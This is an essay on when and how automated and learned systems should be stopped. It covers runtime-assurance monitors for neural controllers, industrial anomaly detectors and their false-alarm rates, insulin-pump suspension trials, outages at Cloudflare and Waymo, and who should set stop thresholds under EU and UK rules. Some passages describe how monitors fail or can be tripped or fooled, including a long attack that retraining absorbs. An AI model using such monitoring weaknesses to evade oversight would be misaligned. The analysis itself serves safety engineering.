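It can be difficult to prove in advance that a controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. Before the learned controller acts, the system checks that a safe plan will still be available afterwards. If the check fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, a system using neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

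The rule for restarting a learned controller can be more relaxed than the rule for resetting a trip. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is good justification. In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller also stays in control permanently once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add a way to switch back to the learned controller, and they retrain it after mistakes while the system keeps running. They tested the design on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

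Switching back automatically is reasonable here, though it wasn't for the pricing program or Facebook's emergency limits. Once the fuel level falls to 6 metres, the tank is recoverable again, and the guarantee depends only on that, not on whether anyone has fixed the learned controller. The plant could still cap handovers at, say, three a day and call an engineer after that, because a controller that keeps approaching the limit is probably faulty.

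The guarantee holds only if the monitor, the switch and the safe controller work and the figures behind them are correct. If rust makes the valve take 20 minutes to close, switching at 8.7 metres is too late. If the gauge sticks at 6 metres, the monitor will let the learned controller fill the tank until it overflows. So the plant still needs the trip at 9.6 metres, with its own sensors. Each plant also needs its own switching rule, and some plants have no simple controller that is safe in every state.

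### Unusual readings

The main advantage of an anomaly detector is that it doesn't require calculating which states are recoverable. But unusual readings can be harmless, as in the costume shop, and a slow fill can pass 8.7 metres while the readings look ordinary.

Tests on industrial data suggest that anomalies are usually a poor reason to halt a plant. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on three sets of recordings from test facilities, which include normal operation and deliberate attacks. They measured how far each detector's prediction errors were from normal and set its threshold so that about 1% of normal training readings would exceed it.

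On later recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, four of the five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings. The fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3%. A plant that stopped whenever one of those four raised an alarm would rarely have run. Normal operation had evidently changed since the detectors were trained, though the test doesn't identify the physical cause. The researchers applied the same measure to all five detectors, so the figures don't reflect the alarm rules that each detector's designers would have used.

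Recalibration helps some detectors. A threshold that followed recent readings cut the NSIBF detector's false alarms to 3.3% of normal readings while catching 71% of attack readings. The same method left another detector, GDN, with false alarms on 10.4% of normal readings and caught only 16% of attack readings. Updating GDN's whole model of normal readings worked better, lowering false alarms to 1.3% and catching 35% of attack readings.

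Updating can also be dangerous, because the detector can learn to treat a long attack as normal. One SWaT attack lasted ten hours. GeCo had not needed an update, and before it was updated, an attack reading had an 89% chance of scoring higher than a normal one. After an update, the chance was 52%, barely better than a coin toss. A slow fault in a learned controller could go undetected in the same way.

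Results look better on HAI, another industrial test system, but a plant would still struggle with the false alarms. Shi and colleagues set a threshold for GDN that was meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings, but it flagged 2.19% of them, along with 72% of attack readings. An alternative scoring rule flagged 0.51% of normal readings but only 38% of attack readings. With a reading every ten seconds, even the lower false alarm rate means about 44 flagged readings on a day without attacks.

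Published scores for attack detectors vary widely. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, lists two methods with F1 scores above 0.97 on both SWaT and WADI, a water-distribution test network. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. But *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI for its own detector, which had the best WADI score of the methods it compared. WADI contains only 15 attacks, and three of them change the readings by less than ordinary noise does.

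Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. Some studies use *point adjustment*, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. If an attack lasts 1,000 readings and the detector flags one of them by luck, point adjustment raises recall from 0.1% to 100%. Shi and colleagues did not use it, and they cite earlier work showing that it can inflate results. The tests used attacks, so none of these scores measures how well a detector would catch a faulty learned controller.

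An anomaly alarm can still trigger a handover to the safe controller if the handover causes little disruption and alarms are rare enough for the learned controller to do useful work between them.

### A randomised trial of an automatic stop

An automatic stop in insulin pumps is one of the few that have been tested in a randomised trial. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much can push their blood glucose dangerously low. A pump delivers insulin through the day while a sensor under the skin tracks glucose. In a *predictive low-glucose suspend* system, a program stops the insulin when it predicts that glucose will soon be too low and restarts it when glucose recovers.

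*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports the PROLOG trial of such a system. The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, each spent three weeks with the automatic stop and three weeks using a pump and sensor without it, in random order. This crossover design compares each participant with themselves, so differences between patients matter much less.

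| | With the automatic stop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Median time with glucose below 70 mg/dL | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Average glucose | 159 mg/dL | 159 mg/dL |
| Time with glucose above 180 mg/dL | 32% | 33% |
| Severe episodes of low glucose | 0 | 1 |

In the trial, the reduction in time below 70 mg/dL was 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.1), or about 12 minutes a day. High glucose from missing insulin, the obvious risk, did not appear. Severe episodes were too rare to compare.

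The pump was off for an average of 104 minutes a day to prevent those 12 minutes of low glucose. Some of that time was probably unnecessary, but insulin already in the body keeps working, so a useful stop has to begin early and last a while. An early threshold was worthwhile because each pause did little harm. The trial doesn't show that stopping a learned controller is equally safe, since the pump was following preset delivery rates.

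Wider evidence supports this. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of pumps that suspend insulin, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in all. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave equipment or other help to three more, which is a reason for some caution. Simpler systems suspend insulin only after glucose has crossed the threshold. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* reports that an early one reduced low glucose in trials but slightly increased high glucose.

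Newer pumps adjust insulin continuously instead of only stopping it. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combines seven randomised trials of one such system, Control-IQ. Compared with standard therapy, the system kept glucose in the target range for an extra 11.75% of the day, or about 2.8 hours, but did not significantly reduce low glucose in the daytime. These trials used a different comparison from PROLOG's, so they can't show which system prevents more lows. Stopping insulin can only prevent the harm of too much insulin, and when PROLOG's participants were outside the target range, their glucose was mostly too high, so they needed a better controller to bring it down.

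### Standards and law

Standards for machine learning in safety systems are still incomplete. In its guidance, HSE treats any learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of its risks. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC TR 5469), covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, as the controller of equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The fuel tank is an example of the second use.

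A more detailed series, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a guide for developers of safety-related systems, with specific material on machine learning. The third part of this ISO/IEC *Artificial intelligence* series will contain worked applications. It was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Machinery that reaches the market before then must comply with the old directive. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects changes in the definition of high-risk machinery to make outside assessment more expensive for some manufacturers, though they can still assess lower-risk machines themselves.

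The EU changed how it regulates AI in machines in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Machinery Regulation might have overlapped with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the main technical requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine will now come through the Machinery Regulation.

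The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. A system performs one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A learned monitor that decides when to shut the tank's valve meets this definition. A system that only optimises performance, such as the learned controller that saves pumping energy, does not.

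This gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the protection system, which is usually the safer design. But the definition of a safety component depends on the provider's purpose, and a controller meant to save energy can overfill a tank as easily as any other. The hazard analysis therefore has to include the controller's failures even when the law does not class it as a safety component.

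## When does stopping do harm of its own?

Stopping an algorithm does harm of its own when people depend on the service, when the system halts somewhere dangerous, or when many systems halt at once. People also learn to ignore or disable a device that repeatedly stops without need, and the code that stops it can have a bug. An operator who counts only the lost service will therefore underestimate C, the harm caused by a stop.

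### Lost service

Cloudflare delivers web pages for other businesses and filters out attacks. One of its machine-learning models scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model bases its predictions on a list of about 60 traits, called features, and the software around it accepts no more than 200. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled the list with duplicates and pushed it past that limit. The software crashed instead of rejecting the list, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later.

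The limit worked like a stop condition that shut down far too much. Only the bot scores were faulty, but the crash took whole websites offline. An older version of the software kept running and gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many human visitors too.

Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), concludes that the software should have let traffic through with a default score. By May 2026, the software kept using the old list if a new one was unreadable, and let traffic through if there was no old one. Engineers call letting traffic through *failing open* and blocking everything *failing closed*. A shop would usually rather serve some bots for an hour than serve nobody, but a login check that failed open would let anyone in. Cloudflare's login service failed closed in November 2025, which locked out legitimate users but protected the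 applications behind it.

Lost service can also fall on a few people instead of everyone, as it did when YouTube's automated systems wrongly removed videos in 2020.

### Cars that stop in the road

A fuel valve can close and stay closed, but a car that stops where it is may block a junction. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also ask a remote worker whether it is safe to go and wait for the answer.

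The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 p.m. their requests to remote staff began to rise far above the usual number. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. The queue grows by 5 a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait seven and a half minutes. At 5 requests a minute, nobody would notice the limit. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

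Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, much of it on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes many more went unrecorded, but says the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

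Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips, yet hundreds of cars still had to get off the streets, and they got in each other's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

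Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. This in effect raises the threshold for stopping, which should cause fewer jams but leaves more decisions at dark junctions to the car's software.

The change dealt with power cuts, but other conditions can cause the same problem. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On 31 March 2026 at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at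 scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

In California, local emergency officials can now close an area to driverless cars electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. A safe stop for a driverless car therefore usually means reaching the kerb or leaving the area, so the part of the system that moves the car has to keep working when the rest has failed.

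### Many systems halting together

Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to the alternating current the grid uses. In North America, this current alternates at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles a second. The frequency drops when demand exceeds supply, and inverters disconnect if it drops too far.

At 11:45 a.m. on 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused a short circuit lasting about a twenty-fourth of a second on a high-voltage line. The line's protection worked normally and the fault did not cut off any solar plant, but solar plants across the region still reduced their output by 1,178 megawatts. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid, explains why.

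About 700 megawatts went because inverters misread the frequency. The short circuit distorted the voltage, and the inverters interpreted the distortion as a frequency below 57 hertz. The grid's true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Another 450 megawatts or so went because the voltage dipped below 90% of normal, and many inverters pause when that happens. They took about two minutes to return to full output. Roughly 100 megawatts more tripped during the pause for reasons that the manufacturers had not yet found. (These estimates are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total.)

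The inverters' misreading of the grid frequency mattered because they responded by disconnecting within 10 milliseconds. A NERC standard listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz, and many manufacturers thought this required inverters to disconnect at that frequency. NERC recommended clarifying that an inverter may disconnect then to protect itself but does not have to.

| Setting | In August 2016 | Afterwards |
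|---|---|---|
| Delay before disconnecting at low frequency | 10 milliseconds | 5 seconds |
| Delay before disconnecting at high frequency | None | 2 seconds |
| Wait before restarting | About 5 minutes | 150 seconds |
| Time to restore output after a low-voltage pause | About 2 minutes | 5 seconds at most |

California's grid operator agreed on the first three changes with the manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency, and NERC recommended the last. The five-second delay is a persistence requirement about 120 times as long as the short circuit.

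When many devices stop at once, they can do harm that a calculation for a single device leaves out. Suppose that 100 solar plants of 50 megawatts each stop falsely once a year. If they stop at different times, the grid loses 50 megawatts on 100 occasions, and its reserves easily cover each loss. If they all misread the same disturbance, the grid loses 5,000 megawatts at once and may have to cut off customers. Both cases involve 100 false stops a year, and each plant's owner loses the same income. The US funds that halted one another in August 2015 also followed a rule that treated each fund separately.

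The problem has been hard to fix. Engineers had identified 11 such losses in California by May 2017, and NERC investigated another large one after the Canyon 2 Fire that October. One manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement before they could keep supplying current at low voltage. In April 2023 many solar plants in Utah dropped out, and NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* still calls such losses a significant risk.

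### Alarms that people ignore and guards that they bypass

Hospitals have measured nuisance alarms more thoroughly than most industries, but the results vary widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms were false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that recorded nearly 1,000 alarms per patient per day, of which only 15.3% were false.

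Part of the difference may come from what researchers count as a false alarm. If a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds, the alarm is accurate, but the nurse doesn't need to act. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that under 23% of intensive-care alarms call for action.

In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded poorly to 57.65% of alarms, either by responding late or by silencing, ignoring or switching them off without investigating the cause. That would make the compliance rate q about 42% in the earlier formula for alarms that need a person to act. A manual on handling alarms helped only a little, reducing the share of poor responses from 61% to 53%. Many of the neglected alarms were probably harmless, so nurses did not necessarily miss half of all emergencies.

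An interlock works without anyone having to respond, but people can bypass it. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and the rest only for certain tasks. These are volunteers' estimates, not inspection results, so the true figure could be quite different. A quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by bypassing. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports about 10,000 such injuries a year in the country.

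Workers most often bypass safeguards while clearing faults, setting up machines and repairing them, because they need to closely watch the machine moving and the guard is in the way. Their hands are also likely to be closest to the moving parts then, so a temporary bypass can remove the protection when workers need it most.

Half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a bypassed safeguard. Firms that tolerated the practice had bypassed safeguards on 33% of their machines, compared with 22.9% at other firms. Discipline may therefore help, but DGUV also blames machines that lack a safe mode for the tasks that lead workers to bypass safeguards.

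If a stop condition halts the costume shop's pricing program at every sale, the owner will switch the condition off before the next sale, when the program is about to change the most prices. A sale mode with wider limits and a fixed end date would give the owner less reason to switch it off. The end date matters because temporary exceptions tend to last, as Citigroup's looser price limit of March 2020 did.

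### A kill switch with a bug

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, 17 days after its bot-detection software failed. Engineers were increasing how much of each web request their firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off with a kill switch.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers followed the standard procedure for the kill switch, which was built to disable misbehaving firewall rules and had worked several times before. But nobody had used it on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules and then collects their results. The kill switch correctly skipped the second set, but the next line of code failed because the results it needed were missing. This bug had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers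 who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

An automatic update containing bad data triggered the November outage, and a deliberate stop triggered the one in December. Both changes reached servers around the world within seconds, without the staged release and automatic rollback that Cloudflare uses for new software. Prince had listed adding more global kill switches as one of the remedies after the first outage.

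A kill switch has to act fast to stop something like Knight's runaway router. Cloudflare's shutdown in December was not that urgent, because the testing tool being turned off had no effect on customers' traffic. Stopping it averted almost no harm, so B was close to zero and even a small chance of a bug was too much to risk. The engineers could have turned the tool off in stages over an hour and lost nothing. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually and leaves instant release for cases that need it.

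### Tripping a stop on purpose

Anyone who can influence the signal that triggers a stop can stop the system. A pedestrian can hold up a driverless car by standing in front of it, and a group can get a post held by reporting it together.

A rival could easily exploit the costume shop's complaint counter. With the earlier settings (10 complaints expected a day, an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 8), 11 false complaints on an ordinary day would raise the running total to 9 and stop the pricing program. If the shop then falls back on an old price list, the rival can undercut it all weekend.

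The shop could make false complaints more expensive by counting only complaints from customers. At £20 a costume, the attack would then cost £220 before refunds, and the rival would have to leave 11 names and addresses. The shop could also count accounts that share a payment card as one. Both defences could undercount real harm, since a fault might affect people who never bought anything, or several members of one family who share a card.

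A stronger defence is to check a second signal that the rival can't influence, such as the share of prices below cost. A surge in complaints alone might slow the program, but it would stop only when both signals indicated harm. This rule would miss harms that appear only in complaints, so someone should still read them promptly.

Requiring a signal to persist before it triggers a stop can also make an attack more expensive. For example, the 15-second wait before a US share halts gives other traders time to trade against a manipulator's bad prices. Keeping the threshold secret offers less protection, because an attacker can look for it by sending five complaints, then eight, and checking whether the algorithm stops.

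Some stops can be limited to authorised people, as California does with its electronic road closures. The operator then has to verify that an order is genuine. This limit works well for commands but badly for reports of harm, because the first person to notice a fault is often someone the company doesn't know.

Quick review makes attacks less rewarding, because attackers gain very little from false reports if a moderator checks the held post within ten minutes. But reviewers can misread the cause. Cloudflare's staff at first mistook the November fault for an attack, partly because a status page hosted elsewhere happened to fail at the same time. Reviewers could also mistake an organised attack for a fault.

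### Can kill switches create systemic risk?

After Knight's losses in 2012, the SEC called for kill switches on trading platforms. Some in the industry objected that shutting down rogue algorithms could backfire, according to *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. If many firms set similar loss limits, a sharp fall in prices could shut down their programs together, removing buyers that the market needed and leaving some firms with unhedged positions.

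Stops that share a signal and a threshold can fail together in this way, as happened at the solar plants. The objection is much weaker against a stop that responds to a program's own malfunction. If Knight had compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, the mismatch would have stopped only Knight's router.

When several algorithms respond to the same signal, staggering their thresholds can keep them from all stopping together. Suppose ten firms each supply a tenth of the buy orders for a share. If all ten stop when the price has fallen 5%, every buy order disappears. If their limits run from 3% to 12% in steps of one percentage point, a 5% fall stops only three of them. The price may still fall to the next limit, but more slowly, which gives other buyers time to arrive. But the firm with the 3% limit will have more false stops, and the one with the 12% limit will react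 late to a real fault.

Staggering shutdown thresholds helps most when the signal only just crosses them. When the manufacturer replayed the Blue Cut disturbance through the inverter model that had misread it, the frequency reading was very close to the 57-hertz setting. Slightly lower settings on some inverters would probably have kept them connected, though a much larger error would have tripped them all.

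Staggering restarts is also worthwhile. After Cloudflare restored the correct file in November, a backlog of login attempts made its control panel hard to use for another 50 minutes. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo sent its cars back to their depots in waves.

The evidence for partial stops is better. NERC found that an inverter that pauses and quickly resumes does less harm to the grid than one that disconnects for five minutes. But a pause can be dangerous if enough systems pause together. In NERC's simulations, one short circuit could lower the voltage at inverters supplying about 7,200 megawatts, so NERC wanted them back at full output within five seconds. A trading firm's equivalent of a partial stop is a control that blocks only orders that would enlarge a position.

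Drills can reveal problems with the procedures and tools that people rely on when a system stops. In both of Cloudflare's outages, security controls kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it on 7 April 2026. San Francisco wants regulators to require joint exercises with driverless-car companies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Dispatchers had already had trouble with Waymo's hotline on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. A drill that summer could have shown that the hotline would not cope with a power cut.

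But a drill tests only what people think to include. Cloudflare's engineers knew their kill switch well, and practising the usual procedure again would not have exposed the bug. They would have had to try the switch on every type of rule, preferably on a few servers carrying no customer traffic. The repairs need the same care. As part of the repair programme, engineers made a change to automate a risky manual process, and Cloudflare (2026) traces another outage, on 20 February 2026, to that change.

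## Who should set the threshold and allow a restart?

Operators should usually set the threshold, because they know most about how their systems behave. But an operator that bears little of the harm has reason to set the threshold too loosely, so a regulator should be able to examine the choice and order a stop if the operator doesn't act. Restarting needs more outside scrutiny than stopping, because an operator loses money while its system is halted and wants it running again.

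### Four arrangements

In the table, a lax threshold is one that lets the algorithm run when it should have stopped.

| Who decides | Who knows most | Who gains from a lax threshold | Who pays for a false stop | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | The operator | The operator, if others bear the harm | The operator and its users | The operator |
| The operator, under published principles | The operator, though a regulator can ask for its reasons | The operator, but it has to defend the number | The operator and its users | The operator, under its written rules |
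| A regulator or standards body, which fixes the number | The regulator about the industry, each operator about its own system | Operators with riskier systems than most | Operators with safer systems than most, and their users | Whoever the rule names, or nobody if the halt ends on a timer |
| A public authority, case by case | Often the authority about the harm and the operator about its cause | The operator, until the order comes | The operator and its users, but hardly the authority | The authority |

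An operator sees its own data first and can often act within minutes, which is a good reason to let it choose the number. Whether it chooses well depends on what it pays for each kind of error. The cost rule says to stop when the probability of harm, p, exceeds C/B, where C is the cost of stopping and B is the harm that stopping would avert. Suppose the operator bears a share t of the cost and a share s of the harm. If it considers only its own losses, it will stop when

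p > tC/(sB)

This gives the right threshold whenever the operator bears the same share of the loss from stopping as of the harm, even if both shares are small. An operator that bears the whole loss from stopping but only a twentieth of the harm will set its threshold 20 times too high. A video platform can set its threshold too low. Suppose the right threshold is 1%, and the platform bears 2% of the loss from a wrong removal and 20% of the harm from a bad video. Its own threshold will be 0.1%, and it will remove far too many videos.

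Fines and compensation can correct a lax threshold by raising s, without the regulator having to know the right threshold for each system. This works only if someone can trace the harm to the algorithm and the company can afford to pay. It also fails if nobody finds out. After mistakenly ending three emergency measures too early, Facebook left them off in December 2020, partly because it thought the error was unlikely to be obvious.

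A threshold fixed by a regulator works best when operators have similar systems and need to stop together. If one exchange halted trading after a 7% fall and another after 9%, sellers could move to the second. But fixed thresholds go out of date, as the Dow's 250-point threshold had by 1996. Companies may also follow them too literally, as the makers of solar inverters did when they read a frequency in a grid standard as a requirement to disconnect. Industrial safety standards avoid some of these problems by fixing how reliable each grade of protection must be and letting each plant's operator work out which grade the plant needs.

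### Europe's draft rules for trading halts

European exchanges choose their own thresholds under principles set by law. A draft standard, RTS 7a, would make those principles more detailed. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published the draft in *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS)* (2025).

Each trading venue would have to write down how it calibrates its halts. It should base the method on how easily an instrument trades, how volatile it is, relevant prices elsewhere and how often the halt was triggered in previous years. The venue would review the method at least once a year and base changes on statistics where it has them. It would also have to be able to justify its thresholds to its national regulator.

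The record of past halts is probably the most useful of these. Suppose a 5% range halted a small company's shares 60 times last year, and an 8% range would have prevented 45 of those halts. The venue can check what the price did after each of the 45. If it usually returned to its earlier level, the halts may have protected people from trading at a mistaken price. If it usually stayed at the new level, the halts mostly delayed a justified change, and the wider range would be better.

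The draft also deals with the regulator's lack of knowledge by making the venue prove its case, which makes sense because the venue has the data. Venues would normally need both a static and a dynamic price range, and a venue that wanted only one would have to show its regulator that one was enough. A few respondents to ESMA's consultation wanted to give their reasons only if asked, but ESMA refused.

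ESMA did make a concession on bonds. Some respondents explained that bond prices often form away from the trading venue, so a large move on the venue may be normal, and that bond venues tend to use other tools, such as warnings. The final draft lets venues without a central order book or periodic auctions use other mechanisms, again if they can show that these are more suitable. If a regulator had fixed one threshold for all instruments, it might have caused many false stops in bonds.

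RTS 7a still appears to be a draft. ESMA sent it to the European Commission on 10 April 2025, and the Commission had three months to decide. The Commission later postponed another standard from the same report, on notifications by firms that trade directly with clients, until at least October 2027. It adopted a third, on trading volumes and transparency, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026). RTS 7a is not among the postponed measures listed in Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non essential level 2 acts* (2025), but that list is only a selection.

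Until RTS 7a applies, venues must follow the existing standard, and ESMA's earlier guidelines remain in place. But the directive behind the standard has already changed. Member states must require exchanges to be able to halt trading in emergencies as well as after sharp price moves, and to publish the principles behind their main settings. If an exchange fails to halt disorderly trading, the national regulator must be able to step in. These duties take effect through national law, which member states had to pass by 29 September 2025, though some countries miss such deadlines, as the law firm CMS notes in *Second ESMA Public Statement on the Application of the MiFID II*.

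It is better for the exchange and the regulator to share this power than for either to decide alone. The exchange can halt a share within seconds using its own threshold, and the regulator can act if that threshold turns out to be too lax.

### Who declares a crisis on a social platform?

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has also left the choice of trigger to the companies it regulates. Its *Crisis response protocol*, published on 9 June 2026, recommends that certain online services prepare a written plan for emergencies. It defines a crisis as an exceptional situation that seriously endangers the British public. The threat must also be highly likely to have caused, or resulted from, a significant increase in certain illegal content or content harmful to children. A local emergency can qualify, as can an event abroad that threatens public safety in the UK.

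The plan covers large services with a medium risk of at least one relevant harm, and services of any size with a high risk. For illegal content, the harms are terrorism, hate, foreign interference, and a group that includes harassment, stalking and threats. For children, they are abuse, hate and violent content. Large services should also open a direct line to the police during a crisis.

Each service chooses the indicators it will watch and reviews them regularly. Ofcom suggests using information from the police, charities, news reports and other platforms, as well as the service's own data, such as a rise in complaints. When the service decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it should activate a crisis team as soon as reasonably practicable. The team might, for example, add moderators, update their guidance or search for harmful posts by keyword. None of Ofcom's examples involves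 slowing or stopping the recommender, though a service is free to do so.

Ofcom gives no number for a "significant increase", so two platforms could each see threats double overnight and disagree about whether that qualifies. The flexibility is reasonable, because a rise that would be alarming on a local forum might be ordinary on a global video service. But it also lets a company that wants to avoid the expense of responding choose indicators that rarely change.

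The check on this comes mostly after the crisis ends, when the service should record its key decisions and assess whether the plan worked. Ofcom can ask for this analysis, but the service doesn't have to publish it. A service that never declares a crisis has nothing to analyse, so the record will cover false stops much better than missed ones. Ofcom could fill this gap by asking such services for their readings of each indicator on dates when other services declared a crisis.

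The plan ends when the situation no longer meets the definition or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The service should then make longer-term changes to its normal operations. A fixed limit keeps emergency measures from becoming permanent by default, but it doesn't stop a company from ending them too soon. Under the same limit, the measures that Facebook introduced on 20 October 2020 could have stayed on until 18 January 2021, 12 days after the attack on the Capitol.

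Several civil society groups and companies objected that the definition was too narrow. They wanted it to cover pandemics and environmental disasters, and some wanted to include misinformation. Ofcom replied that going further would exceed its powers, because its codes exist to help services meet their duties on illegal content and content harmful to children. This is a fair reading of its role, but it leaves a large gap. The 2020 video promoting hydroxychloroquine, which inspired one of the proposals for a virality breaker, would probably not have triggered the plan.

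In June the measures were still drafts. The UK technology department's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* says the government laid them before Parliament under a procedure that lets them go ahead unless either House objects. It also says Ofcom sped up this part of its work after the disorder that followed the 2024 Southport murders. Even once in force, the measures are recommendations. A service that follows them is treated as meeting the related legal duties, while one that doesn't must show that its alternative works as well. Ofcom planned to publish most of its other decisions from the same consultation in autumn 2026, including those on fraud, suicide and self-harm, and child sexual abuse.

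Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives the decision to a public authority instead.

| | Ofcom's crisis plan | Article 36 of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the crisis | The service | The European Commission, on the recommendation of a board of national regulators |
| What counts | A serious threat to public safety linked to illegal content or content harmful to children | Extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in a significant part of the EU |
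| Which services | Large services at medium risk, and any at high risk | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Who chooses the measures | The service | The service, though the Commission can require it to reconsider |
| How long it lasts | Up to 90 days | Up to three months, which the Commission can extend by up to three more |
| Legal force | Recommended, once Parliament's process is complete | Binding |

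The EU's mechanism covers pandemics and doesn't depend on a platform admitting to a problem. The Commission must also publish its decision, so outsiders can judge whether the crisis justified it. But the mechanism will be slow, because the board has to make a recommendation first. It could hardly have helped with Instagram's surge of violent videos in February 2025, which was over within days. Even a platform's own crisis team might have acted too late. To stop faults that fast, a platform needs to set the threshold beforehand.

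The Commission's power also raises a worry that Ofcom's plan mostly avoids, which is that officials who can declare a crisis might use that power to pressure platforms over legal speech. The time limit, the requirement that any action be strictly necessary, and the platform's freedom to choose its own measures all reduce that risk. They don't remove it, because a company facing the Commission may well do more than the order requires.

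### A stop by order

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still running on city streets.

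An order like this doesn't need a threshold fixed in advance, which helped here because a rule based on crash or injury counts would not have been triggered. The highway patrol was also well placed to know what had happened, since its own cars were involved. The order barred the service's cars only from the type of road where they had gone wrong, so most of the service could continue.

But a state can act only within its borders, and cars in other states may well run the same software. Waymo's own pause covered those cars too. The company was in a much better position to know where else the fault could occur, although it paused only after the state had acted.

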